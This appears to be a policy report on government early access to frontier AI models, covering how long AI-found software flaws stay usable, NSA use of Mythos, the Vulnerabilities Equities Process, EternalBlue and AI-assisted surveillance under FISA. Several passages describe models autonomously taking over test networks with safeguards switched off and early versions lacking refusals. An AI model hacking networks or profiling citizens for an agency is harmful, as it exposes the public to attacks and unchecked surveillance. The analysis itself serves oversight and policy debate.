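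Both studies are imperfect guides to the flaws an agency holds. Herr and colleagues probably missed some rediscoveries, because people had little reason to report a flaw once a patch was out. They also studied only flaws that somebody had chosen to report, and spies may prefer flaws that are harder to find. They acknowledge that they can't make a strong claim about an agency's stock. Ablon and Bogart studied exploits closer to what a government might use, but their sample was small and came from one group. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* notes that their RAND study measured how often secret flaws became public, while critics of stockpiling mostly worry about rival spy agencies finding them in secret.

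Rediscoveries are concentrated in the first month, which also suggests that a single λ is too simple. Some flaws are easy to find and disappear quickly, while others last for years. Suppose half of the 1,000 flaws disappear at λ = 4 and half at λ = 0.1. About 460 would remain after one year and about 300 after five. Using the average rate of 2.05 for all of them would leave about 130 after one year and none after five. An agency's oldest flaws are therefore likely to be the hardest for anyone else to find.

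### How AI has changed the rate

The 2026 evidence consists mostly of counts and individual cases, which don't yield a new value for λ. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is measurably changing the pace at which people find and exploit flaws. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that the number of flaws disclosed during the year passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than double the total for 2025. If secret stocks also shrank twice as fast as in RAND's data, λ would be 0.29 and about 750 of the 1,000 flaws would remain after a year. A λ of 2 would be almost fourteen times the rate in RAND's data.

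Flaws that an agency finds with AI could still disappear much faster than the average. Ablon and Bogart noted that even deeply buried flaws can be rediscovered often if several researchers search in the same way. Frontier models from different companies may well search in similar ways, and anyone can point them at the same popular software. In November, OpenAI said that one of its models had found and patched nearly 1,000 security issues in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* that a third of the flaws were already under public discussion. That overlap is large, but it doesn't show that the model found those flaws independently.

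Software flaws are also harder to keep secret than they used to be. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a developer whose AI agents found an exploit "just by knowing roughly what it was about", well before the public patch. An agency that accidentally reveals which part of a program it is attacking may now be revealing the flaw as well.

Patching has sped up as well. Canonical, the company behind the Ubuntu version of Linux, moved to a two-week update cycle because AI was finding so many bugs, according to Slashdot's *AI Finds So Many Linux Bugs, Canonical Changes to a Two-Week Stable* (2026). But many users can't keep up. SC Media's *Linux kernel security faces challenge with surge in CVEs* (2026) reports that the kernel's developers published 432 flaws in two days in July. A security architect at the internet company Akamai said it was becoming impractical to review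 and patch each one, and that large organisations must complete long testing procedures before updating. The total overstates the danger somewhat, since almost any fixed bug that affects security can be counted, but administrators still have to decide which ones matter.

Hurried fixes can fail or cause new damage. Hendrix and Faler mention a week of outages in November at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, the NSA and others, which suggested that the rush to patch was breaking systems. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had two frontier models write patches for six serious and complex flaws. The models seldom fixed a flaw completely without changing how the program behaved, and they often blocked only some of the ways to exploit it. Although six difficult cases can't establish how AI-written patches perform in general, they show why an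 agency might still be able to use a flaw that the manufacturer has marked as fixed.

The historical rate is therefore probably too low for a popular browser that updates itself, where λ could be near 2. It may still be about right for an old hospital device or an abandoned program, because finding a flaw sooner doesn't help if nobody installs a fix. In *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*, Google's deSouza (2026) expects AI eventually to make code harder to exploit than ever, but calls the transition "a critical window of risk". A head start is worth most during that transition, when models can find many flaws and defenders have fixed few of them.

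### Repeated leads

The calculations so far have assumed one stock of flaws from one head start. If a better model comes out every 60 days and an agency always gets it 30 days early, the agency is ahead for 30 days, level with everyone else for the next 30, and then ahead again. It leads half the time, or about 180 days a year, although each lead lasts only 30 days.

The share of time the agency leads is the length of its head start divided by the time between releases, up to 100%. With a 30-day head start, it would lead a quarter of the time if better models came every 120 days, and all of the time if they came every 30 days. A 43-day head start, the longest the executive order's terms would have allowed with GPT-5.6, would cover 72% of a 60-day release cycle.

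Real release schedules are less regular. Figures in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) imply that Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 84 days after Fable 5. An agency that received each Fable model 30 days early would have led for about 36% of that cycle. If it had the same early access to models from three companies, each releasing every 84 days at evenly staggered times, it would get a new model every 28 days and always be ahead. This is an upper limit, because companies don't space their releases evenly, and a model that only matches a rival's public product gives no lead. But it shows why access to "all the models", as the NSA's deputy director put it, could be worth much more than access to one company's.

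Repeated leads also refill the stock. Suppose the agency adds 100 flaws every 60 days and loses them at the fast rate, λ = 2. Half of each batch would be gone in about four months, but the stock would settle into a range of roughly 260 to 360 flaws. At λ = 0.145, it would keep growing for years towards about 4,200. These figures assume that each new model finds as many usable flaws as the last, which would no longer hold if developers used the same models to fix flaws in their code before releasing it.

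### What shortens or lengthens a lead

Competition between AI companies shortens the lead a government agency gets from early access to a single model. According to The Decoder, Anthropic estimated that tools comparable to Mythos could be widely available within six to 24 months. OpenAI released a similar model within two months. But if the agency also gets early access to the rival's model, competition mainly gives it new leads more often.

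Open-weight models put a looser limit on the lead. For each major open-weight release, Raschka looked up when a publicly available proprietary model had first reached the same score on an index of general ability. Several flagship open-weight models were two to six months behind at release. The best open-weight model on 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had been 64 days behind at its release, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, 175 days. By 3 December those gaps had grown to 93 and 177 days, because a model's gap keeps growing after its release. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) estimates a typical lag of about 4.4 months from data on the length of tasks models can complete, and cites an estimate of about four months by the research organisation Epoch AI.

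These lags start on the day the proprietary model became public, so an agency that had it 30 days earlier would have been 94 days ahead of Kimi and 205 days ahead of Ergo. The lag matters most to people whom AI companies refuse to serve or whose requests a public model would reject, because the agency's lead over them may last until an open-weight model catches up. The figures are for general ability, and the lag in hacking could be shorter or longer.

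Leads last longest when the public never gets the model. Raschka notes that AI companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If so, an agency with access to those models would have a longer lead than the published lags. Suppose an agency finds 1,000 flaws with a new model, and λ is 0.145 while the model is secret and 2 once everyone has it. If the company releases the model after 30 days, about 160 flaws remain at the end of a year. If the company withholds the model all year and no rival matches it, about 865 remain. An agency's own discoveries can stay secret even longer, as some of the NSA's did in cryptography.

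### When the premise holds

A single 30-day head start has lasting effects if the agency uses it to break into networks or copy data, because later patches don't undo either. The agency might be able to use the flaws it finds in neglected systems for years, but it might lose most of those in well-maintained programs within months of a comparable model's release. Disclosure rules could make it give up some flaws sooner.

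A government agency with regular early access to new models can keep its advantage more easily, since it can replace what it loses. A lasting advantage is least likely when the agency only tests a model, reports the flaws it finds and does not use it in operations. It then keeps its staff's experience and perhaps some tools, but little else that would give it power over anyone.

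## Finding software flaws first

An agency that finds a flaw in widely used software can tell the manufacturer, who then writes a patch, or keep quiet and use the flaw to break into other people's systems. Finding the flaw takes the same work either way, which is why the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier AI companies, calls the use of language models in security "inherently dual use".

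It is hard for an agency to use the same flaw for both spying and defense. Once the agency reports a flaw, the manufacturer's patch goes to every customer, including foreign militaries that run the software, so the flaw usually loses its value for spying. Keeping the flaw secret leaves the agency's own country exposed to anyone else who finds it. An agency can sometimes protect its own network without telling the manufacturer, by changing settings or blocking certain traffic. It then has less reason to report the flaw, while hospitals and businesses that don't know about it remain exposed.

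A 30-day head start can be enough time to carry out an attack but not to complete a defence, which requires thousands of organisations to install a patch.

### What the models can do

Anthropic set up Project Glasswing in April 2026 to let defenders use Mythos Preview first. By 22 May about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in their own software, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Anthropic model. In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations to the project, as it announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

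Anthropic also ran the model on more than 1,000 open-source projects, and by its figures, maintainers patched flaws far more slowly than the model found them. The model reported 6,202 flaws that it rated high or critical. Security firms, and occasionally Anthropic itself, checked 1,752 of these and found that 1,587 were real and 1,094 were as serious as the model had estimated. Anthropic had told the projects' maintainers about 530 serious flaws, and they had patched 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up.

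That left 455 serious flaws that maintainers knew about and had not visibly fixed, plus 827 that Anthropic had confirmed but not yet reported. Anyone who could read the company's files in May would have had a list of nearly 1,300 serious flaws in software that much of the internet depends on. Anthropic says it was probably undercounting patches, so some of the 455 may already have been fixed. It was also still early in the 90 days that the industry normally allows for a fix.

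In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier called the project a public relations success, denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust figures it wouldn't explain in detail. The last objection is fair, because outsiders could not check the 10,000 figure. The claim about other models is harder to defend, because Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the simulated attacks that the UK's AISI was then using as tests, and Mozilla's patches are real regardless of the publicity.

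By December, OpenAI's models had passed a much harder test. AISI and the security firm SpecterOps had spent five months building the test, a simulated company network called Zero Energy, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. Unlike AISI's earlier networks, Zero Energy had no deliberate weak path for models to find. GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

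The conditions favoured the models. The AI Security Institute switched off their hacking safeguards, so the results don't show what a member of the public could do (*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. All 12 runs succeeded, but they were on the same network, and at the usual 95% confidence level the true success rate could be as low as 78%.

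The first of these conditions may hold for an agency with early access, since its version of a model may come without safeguards. At the median speed, one copy of GPT-6.2 Astra running continuously for 30 days could finish about 46 such attacks for under $8,000, and an agency could run many copies at once. Real networks have defenders and differ from one another, so this estimate shows only that neither computing cost nor time would be the main obstacle.

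Models did less well in tests on real products. The security company Irregular tests whether models can find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, roughly two to four times the rates for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite". A spy agency's human specialists probably still matter most on targets that difficult.

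Attackers outside government have so far gained less from AI than these results might suggest. In September an NCSC official argued that AI would help attackers more than defenders, but by then software makers had issued patches at record rates without a comparable rise in attacks (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). Two months later the NCSC did see a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks, but none of them used new flaws (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Criminals can make money from organisations that neglect basic security. Unknown flaws are most useful against the well-defended targets that interest an intelligence agency, such as foreign ministries and telephone networks.

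### Reported use by the NSA

What the public knows about the NSA's work with Mythos comes mainly from four news stories, all of which relied on unnamed people.

The first report was an Axios story in April. Two sources said the NSA was using Mythos Preview, and one said use was spreading within the Defense Department, but it was unclear what the NSA was using the model for. The Pentagon and Anthropic declined to comment, and the NSA did not respond.

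In June the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had placed about half a dozen engineers inside the NSA to help adapt the model, even as the company fought the Pentagon over its limits on military use. The newspaper's sources expected Mythos to be useful for getting into networks in countries such as China or Iran. Ferreira noted that they did not know whether the engineers were helping with live operations. Some accounts describe the NSA as using Mythos "for offensive cyber operations", while TechRepublic's *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning* reports that the agency started with its own systems, moved on to Microsoft systems and then began exploring offensive use. The Microsoft stage deserves more attention than it got, because most large organisations run Microsoft software and finding a flaw there could have protected or exposed a great many people.

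Later that month an official told the Associated Press about a test on classified US networks, the exercise that Senator Warner had described as a break-in. The official said that Mythos had found flaws within hours but, as The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (2026) points out, did not say that it had exploited them.

According to DiMolfetta's summary, current and former officials told the New York Times in August that the NSA was using Mythos to test the defences of US military networks and was also evaluating how well the model could find weaknesses in foreign networks.

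The four stories are consistent with one another, and the deputy director's public wish for "all the models" makes them more believable. They give good reason to think the NSA had Mythos, used it on American systems and considered using it on foreign ones. None of this confirms that the agency has broken into a foreign network using a flaw that Mythos found.

### The Vulnerabilities Equities Process

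When a US agency learns of a flaw that the manufacturer doesn't know about, a White House policy called the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP) governs whether it reports the flaw. "Equities" are the interests that different agencies have in the outcome. The policy dates from 2010, and the White House published a charter for it in November 2017. Under the charter, a flaw goes through these steps:

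1. The agency that found the flaw decides whether it qualifies, which requires it to be newly discovered and not publicly known. The agency then submits the flaw with a recommendation to disclose it or keep it.
2. A secretariat, which the NSA runs, notifies the other members within one business day.
3. Members with an interest in the flaw have five business days to agree or object. If they object, the agencies try to settle the matter among themselves.
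4. If they can't, the Equities Review Board decides, by consensus if possible and otherwise by majority vote.
5. A member that disagrees with the result can take it to the National Security Council.
6. If the decision is to disclose, the government tells the manufacturer, within seven business days when possible. If the decision is to keep the flaw, the board reconsiders it every year.

Ten departments and agencies sit on the board: the departments of Defense, Justice, State, Treasury, Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security, the CIA, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, and the Office of Management and Budget. The NSA takes part through Defense and the FBI through Justice. Intelligence, military and law enforcement agencies don't have an automatic majority, but no one outside the executive branch has a vote.

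The board weighs four kinds of interest. For defence, it asks how widely people use the product, how much damage an attacker could do, how likely others are to find the flaw, and whether users would install a patch. For intelligence and law enforcement, it asks how valuable the flaw is against important targets and whether agencies have another way in. The other two interests are the government's relations with industry and with foreign partners. The charter favours disclosure unless there is a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using the flaw, but it assigns no weights to these interests, so two reasonable boards could decide the same case differently.

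The charter exempts flaws from a vote if they are subject to agreements with partners or involved in sensitive operations. The agency that holds such a flaw records it internally and reports it to the board's chair. A classified annex contains the details, so the public can't tell how wide the exceptions are.

Since 2019, Congress has required an annual report on the process, with an unclassified count of disclosures. The first count to become public, which the journalist Kim Zetter reported in February 2025, was for 2023. The government disclosed 39 flaws that year, ten of which had first come up for review in earlier years. The count leaves out how many flaws the government kept secret, which matters most for the concentration of power. In 2015 the NSA said that it had historically disclosed more than 91% of the flaws it reviewed internally in products made or used in the United States.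 That figure does not show whether the agency used the flaws before disclosing them, and the rest could include the most valuable ones.

Even if the process worked well for dozens of flaws a year, it would struggle with the number that AI can find. Suppose the NSA used a model to find 1,000 serious flaws, a tenth of what Glasswing's partners found in about a month, and the board spent ten minutes on each. The reviews would take about 167 hours, or four weeks of full-time work. Michael Daniel, who oversaw the process as President Obama's cybersecurity coordinator, argues in *After the Flood* (2026) that the government must change how it decides which flaws to keep secret because AI is finding so many. An automatic rule could clear most of the queue. Disclosing every flaw unless an agency asked for a review would get most of them to manufacturers, whereas keeping every flaw secret until the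 board had time to review it would create a stockpile.

### Flaws found with a company's model

The charter predates these models, but its ordinary meaning covers a flaw that NSA staff find by running Mythos on software, whoever owns the model, just as it covers a flaw they find with any other tool. Other cases are less clear.

The charter counts a flaw as "publicly known" if the manufacturer knows about it, even if nobody else does. Once Anthropic reports a flaw to a maintainer, the flaw therefore falls outside VEP review, although users may have to wait weeks for a patch. An agency that found or learned of one of the 455 reported but unpatched flaws could use it during that time without a decision by the board. Other laws would still apply to the operation. This gap existed before AI, but fewer flaws fell within it.

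Contracts could also keep findings out of the review process. Executive Order 14409 provides for nondisclosure and intellectual-property requirements when a developer gives the government access to a model. An agency might treat such terms as a partner agreement and claim that the charter's exception covers what the model found. Something loosely similar happened in 2016, when the FBI paid an outside party for a way into the iPhone of one of the San Bernardino attackers. The FBI then said it couldn't submit the method for review because it hadn't bought the rights to the technical details, which left it able to use the flaw but without enough information to report it.

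AI agents could make this more common. In AISI's test, the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools without a person directing each step. An agency could give such an agent a target and receive the documents it wanted and a long technical log. If nobody checked the log for new flaws, the agency would benefit from any flaw the agent had used without anyone having submitted it or decided to keep it. Requiring staff to extract and register every new flaw from these logs would prevent this, and models could do much of that work.

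### The clearinghouse

The Treasury-led clearinghouse in Executive Order 14409 deals with many of the same flaws, but its purpose is defensive. Under a separate clause, CISA is asked to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. If the clearinghouse gets patches to such places sooner, it will reduce the number of flaws that attackers, including the NSA, can use.

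The order never mentions the VEP. It doesn't require the clearinghouse to pass every confirmed flaw to the manufacturer, and it doesn't stop the NSA from using what it learns there. Under the order, the clearinghouse would also "deconflict" scanning. This most likely means that companies and agencies should avoid scanning the same code twice or disrupting each other's systems. But intelligence agencies also use the word for keeping one operation from exposing another, and in that sense the NSA could steer defenders away from a flaw it was using. The text in the Federal Register doesn't make clear which meaning is intended.

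Companies might hold back findings if they suspected this. A simple rule would help. Any flaw that reaches the clearinghouse would go to the manufacturer, and the NSA could ask for a delay only through the VEP. The agency would lose little, because if a company has found a flaw with a commercial model, rivals could soon find it too.

Experts doubted that the clearinghouse, known as Gold Eagle, could do everything the government promised, but thought it could help organisations decide what to patch first, according to Geller (2026), in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*. That would be useful because the shortage in 2026 has been of people to fix flaws.

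### EternalBlue

EternalBlue was an NSA exploit for a flaw in the way Windows computers share files. In May 2017, the Washington Post reported, citing former officials, that the agency had used it for more than five years. The officials said it had produced an extraordinary amount of foreign intelligence, and one compared using it to "fishing with dynamite". They also recalled discussions about whether the flaw was so dangerous that the agency should tell Microsoft.

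The NSA told Microsoft about the flaw only after learning that someone had stolen EternalBlue, the agency's tool for exploiting it. Microsoft issued a patch on 14 March 2017. A month later a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue, and on 12 May the WannaCry attack used it to spread to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, locking their files and demanding payment. The United States later blamed North Korea. In England the attack disrupted at least 81 of 236 health trusts, according to the National Audit Office, and the health service estimated that it led to more than 19,000 cancelled appointments. In June the NotPetya attack, which the United States attributed to the Russian military, used EternalBlue along with other methods. The White House estimated that NotPetya caused $10 billion in damage.

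Users had 59 days to install the patch before WannaCry. Every infected NHS organisation was running Windows systems that were unpatched or no longer supported, so they were partly to blame. But if the NSA had reported the flaw five years earlier, most users would have had the fix long before anyone stole the exploit. Reporting it would have meant giving up those years of intelligence, whose value the public can't judge.

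An agency that uses a software flaw in an attack risks revealing it to the target, so rivals may be able to obtain such tools without stealing them. In 2019 the security company Symantec reported that a Chinese hacking group had been using variants of other NSA tools since at least March 2016, a year before the Shadow Brokers published them. Symantec thought the group might have worked out how to build them by studying an NSA attack.

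The NSA gained intelligence from EternalBlue, but hospitals and shipping companies bore most of the losses after it leaked. The case shows who is harmed when secrecy fails, but it is in one respect a poor example of power concentration, because the NSA's secret ended up with its enemies. If an agency used AI to find a larger stock of flaws, a single leak could release more of them, although modern models might also shorten the time each flaw stays useful.

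### China's 48-hour rule

China is the nearest thing to a test of what happens when the law lets a state see software flaws first. Since 1 September 2021, companies that supply network products in China have had to report flaws in them to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of learning of them. The rules also forbid people to give unpublished details to foreigners other than the manufacturer or, in most cases, to publish details before a fix is available. In late 2021 the ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud business after one of its engineers told the maintainers of Log4j, a widely used software component, about a severe flaw and the company failed to inform the ministry quickly.

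These reports could plausibly reach China's hackers. *Sleight of Hand* (2023), an Atlantic Council paper by Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso, traces the route using Chinese documents. The ministry shares the reports with the national computer emergency centre, whose partners include part of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian spy agency. The evidence shows who could see the reports, but it does not trace a particular flaw from a company's report to an attack.

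Microsoft went further in its *Digital Defense Report 2022*, which said that groups based in China had used more zero-days over the previous year and that this "likely" reflected the first full year of the reporting rule. Microsoft sees a great deal of hostile activity, so its opinion carries weight. But at least one of its examples, an attack on the file-transfer program Serv-U, came in July 2021, before the rule took effect. Google's Project Zero team also counted more zero-days in use by attackers of all kinds, 58 in 2021 compared with 25 in 2020, and attributed the increase mainly to better detection and disclosure.

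Later counts do not show a steady rise. Google and its subsidiary Mandiant attributed seven zero-days to Chinese state-backed groups in 2022, 12 in 2023 and five in 2024. If the true rate had stayed at eight a year, chance alone would produce a spread at least this wide about one time in five. The counts are too small to show a moderate effect in either direction, and they include only attacks that investigators detected and traced to China. A state with more flaws to choose from might use each one more sparingly and so get caught less often.

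Chinese intelligence already had a first look at some flaws, which also blurs the comparison between before and after. In 2017 the security company Recorded Future found that China's national vulnerability database, which the Ministry of State Security runs, tended to publish serious flaws more slowly than minor ones. The company concluded that the ministry was probably checking the serious ones for use in operations. After Recorded Future published its findings, the database's operators changed the original publication dates of at least 267 entries, which made the delays harder to see. This is stronger evidence of intent than the attack counts, but it doesn't show how many extra attacks resulted.

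The Chinese case makes it more likely that a spy agency with a first look will use some of what it sees, but it gives no reliable estimate of how much. The United States has stronger checks in some ways. China compels companies to report flaws and puts the reports within reach of its spies, whereas American developers can lawfully refuse to hand over a model, and the VEP at least gives the Commerce and Treasury departments a vote on many flaws. But an agency with early access to a frontier model would have more freedom than China's ministry, which receives flaws that other people have already found in products sold there. The agency can choose which software to search, and nobody else need know which flaws it has found.

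## Surveillance of citizens

Surveillance of citizens depends more on what an agency can do with data it already holds than on software flaws that help it get new data. Agencies have long held far more data than their staff could read. "Volume has always been a problem," Imbordino, the NSA's cybersecurity chief, said in September, according to Defense One. The NSA once recorded virtually every mobile phone call in the Bahamas and kept the recordings for 30 days, according to Just Security's *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance*, and its staff probably couldn't have listened to them all.

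### The labour limit

An intercepted call is useful only after someone has translated it, identified the speakers, connected it to other records and decided whether it matters. Investigators then have to follow it up. An agency with limited staff must therefore leave most people alone. Large-scale surveillance also needs many employees, any of whom might object or talk to a journalist.

During the Vietnam War, the US Army ran about 1,500 agents to monitor civil rights, anti-war and women's groups, and kept files on at least 100,000 Americans, according to Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*. At that ratio of about 67 files per agent, keeping files on a million people would have taken 15,000 agents.

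A capable language model can do most of the desk work:

1. It reads the raw material. Older software needed analysts to sort information into categories such as names and phone numbers, while a model can take in transcripts, reports and posts as they are.
2. It links records that belong to the same person. Older software looked for a shared identifier, but a model can also use what people write about and how they write.
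3. It searches by meaning. An analyst can ask who is likely to join a protest, and the model can pick out people who never used the word.
4. It summarises what it has found about each person, drawing on thousands of documents if necessary.

Posting under a false name used to offer some protection. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) concludes that online platforms should assume that others can link such accounts to real identities at scale. The researchers could check matches only for people whose identities they already knew, so the matching may be less accurate for people who hide their identities carefully.

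A model can't interview a witness or arrest anyone. But it can tell a small number of investigators where to go.

### A million people's messages

Suppose an agency holds all the messages of a million people, each of whom sends and receives 1,000 words a day. An analyst reads 250 words a minute, works 1,800 hours a year and costs $150,000 a year. Reading a year of messages once would take about 24 million hours, so the agency would need 13,500 analysts, at a cost of about $2 billion.

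AI companies charge by the token, a fragment of text. If three words make four tokens, and a model costs $1 per million tokens it reads and $5 per million it writes, reading the same messages would cost about $490,000. Writing a 500-token summary of each person every week would add $130,000. The total of about $620,000 is roughly 1/3,300 of the analysts' cost. Even at ten times those prices, the total would be only about $6 million.

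The agency would still want people to check the results. If the model flagged 1% of the population and an analyst spent two hours on each case, 11 analysts could check a year's cases.

All these inputs are assumptions, and secure government computers may cost more than a commercial service. But the analysts would still cost more even if the assumptions were wrong by a factor of 100. There is also no public evidence that a US agency holds every message of a million Americans. Providers can't hand over the content of end-to-end encrypted messages, for example, because they can't read it.

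### The law on collecting data

Three sources supply much of the data that US intelligence agencies hold on Americans, and different rules apply to each.

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) lets agencies make US communications companies hand over the messages of foreigners abroad. A special court approves the procedures but not the individual targets, who numbered 349,823 in 2025. When a target writes to an American, the agencies get that message too.

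Congress let Section 702 expire on 12 June 2026. The House had rejected a short extension the day before by 198 votes to 218, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *A Bad Few Weeks for Mass Surveillance* (2026). Collection continues because the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approved another year of it in March. That approval ends on 17 March 2027, according to Sledge's *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (2026). After that, the government would generally need a separate court order for each target, with probable cause to believe that the target was a foreign power or its agent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026).

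Supporters hope to renew the law before then by attaching it to the annual defence bill. Representative Jim Himes, who also favoured early access for the NSA, wanted Congress to act before the new members arrived, because he expected them to pass "a very different 702" (Baratta, 2026, in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*). Opponents want agencies to get a warrant before searching the data for Americans' messages. As of 18 November, it was still unsettled whether the defence bill would include a renewal, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

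Executive Order 12333 governs most US intelligence collection outside the United States. It permits bulk collection, in which an agency takes a whole stream of data without naming a target, as the NSA did in the Bahamas. No court supervises collection under the order, and the executive branch writes the rules for how agencies handle Americans' data.

Agencies also buy data. In *Carpenter* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the government needs a warrant to make a phone company hand over seven days of a customer's location history. In June 2026, *Chatrie* extended that reasoning to shorter periods. The government maintains that these rulings cover only data it compels companies to produce, so it can buy similar records from data brokers without a warrant. Several branches of the military have reportedly bought access to a database of internet traffic that grows by more than 100 billion records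 a day. A bill to ban many such purchases passed the House in 2024, but the Senate never took it up.

### Lawful uses of a model

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court has allowed machines to read Section 702 data since 2023. That year the NSA changed its rules so that "processing", which includes any machine action to identify, label or organise messages, no longer counts as a search. *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries*, a Texas Law Review note, reports that the court accepted this change and approved a similar CIA system in 2024. The court reasoned that privacy is at stake when someone retrieves or uses a message, and that a machine that only prepares the data intrudes less than a human reader. A person must still start each search, have a foreign-intelligence purpose and record a reason. The technology is classified, but the note argues that it probably resembles a search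 engine with a language model built in.

| Use of a model | Legal position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Sorting and labelling Section 702 messages | The court has allowed automated processing by the NSA and CIA |
| Answering an analyst's question from those messages | Allowed with a foreign-intelligence purpose and a recorded reason |
| Starting its own searches of those messages | Probably not allowed |
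| Summarising calls collected in bulk overseas | Allowed within the executive branch's own rules |
| Profiling Americans from bought location data | Agencies treat it as lawful without a warrant |

Even lawful uses of a model can shift power by giving officials far more information about their opponents than their opponents have about them. Suppose an agency buys location records for a large city and uses a model to list everyone who attended three opposition rallies, along with their jobs, friends and debts. The government interprets the law as allowing it to buy the records without a warrant. An intelligence agency would need a foreign-intelligence purpose, but Just Security argues that the administration has made such a purpose easier to find by designating foreign groups as terrorist organisations, which lets officials investigate Americans with even remote connections to them.

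The Texas Law Review note argues that Section 702 is less of a concern because agencies choose their targets for foreign intelligence, so the data reveal much less of an American's life than a phone would. This is a good argument about Section 702, but it doesn't apply to bought location and browsing records, which cover ordinary life.

Models also weaken rules even when agencies follow them. Agencies normally delete unreviewed information about Americans after five years, unless a senior official decides in writing that it has intelligence value. A model could draft thousands of justifications for keeping such information. An official who signed 1,000 of them in an eight-hour day would have about 29 seconds to review each.

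Intelligence reports usually replace an American's name with a label such as "USP1", and an analyst who wants the name has to file a request. Just Security warns that a model could work out the name from the details in several reports, leaving no request on file.

Official figures might not reveal such changes. By the FBI's count, its searches for Americans fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025. The count depends on someone entering a name, email address or similar term to find a particular person. If an analyst asks a model a general question and it returns an American's messages, the analyst may not have entered any such term. The count could then be low even while analysts scrutinise more people more closely. Simpler tools can also cause this problem. In March 2026 the court objected to search filters that let analysts pull out Americans' messages without the required records, according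 to a WIRED report that *Senators* (2026) summarises.

### What NSA officials have said

Imbordino expected AI to help analysts find useful information faster. He said they would probably soon use it to compare scattered pieces of information, which can now take days or weeks. This is close to the linking and summarising described above. However, he did not mention Americans' data, and the NSA also collects signals from radar and weapons systems. He was mostly describing plans rather than results.

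In the August remarks that DiMolfetta reported, Kosiba promised that a human would always "double-, triple-check" that the agency was obeying the law. Such checks are useful, but whether they protect citizens depends on who decides whom the model should look for as well as on who reviews the results. In the example of a million people, 11 analysts could check everyone the model flagged, and each check might find that the agency had followed the rules. But the analysts would not have decided whom the model should look for, and they would have read almost nothing about the other 990,000 people.

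### Whether getting a model early matters

On one reading, early access adds almost nothing to surveillance, because the state's advantage comes from data that others don't have. When a hacking model becomes public, software makers can use it to fix flaws, but citizens can't use a public model to read the NSA's archive or to stop the agency from reading their records. The state therefore keeps its advantage after release, and it doesn't need a head start. An agency that gets a model 30 days later can still read most of the same records, since it may keep them for five years. An older model could also do much of the sorting. A new one would matter more if it could open stored messages that the agency cannot yet read.

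Early access may matter because it gives an agency special terms and time to build a system before anyone has made rules for it. An early version with its refusals removed might rank citizens by their political views, which a public model might refuse to do. Once analysts depend on a system, officials can argue that restricting it would endanger the country. The government already makes that argument for Section 702, saying that more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on it, according to Michigan Public (2026).

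For a 30-day lead, the evidence favours the first reading. Executive Order 14409 selects models for their hacking ability, which has little to do with summarising phone calls. Many analysts also seem to have had worse models than the public, since the White House directive of June 2026 called for faster purchasing to help them catch up.

A developer's refusal to allow surveillance matters, but an agency can negotiate it away at any time. Restore the Fourth's *Why Bother Querying FISA Databases When You Can Prompt Instead* quotes press coverage of a dispute in which the Pentagon reportedly wanted Anthropic to let it analyse bulk commercial data on Americans, such as location and browsing records. Anthropic refused to allow mass domestic surveillance. The model involved, Claude, had been on public sale for years, so the dispute was about permitted uses rather than the timing of access.

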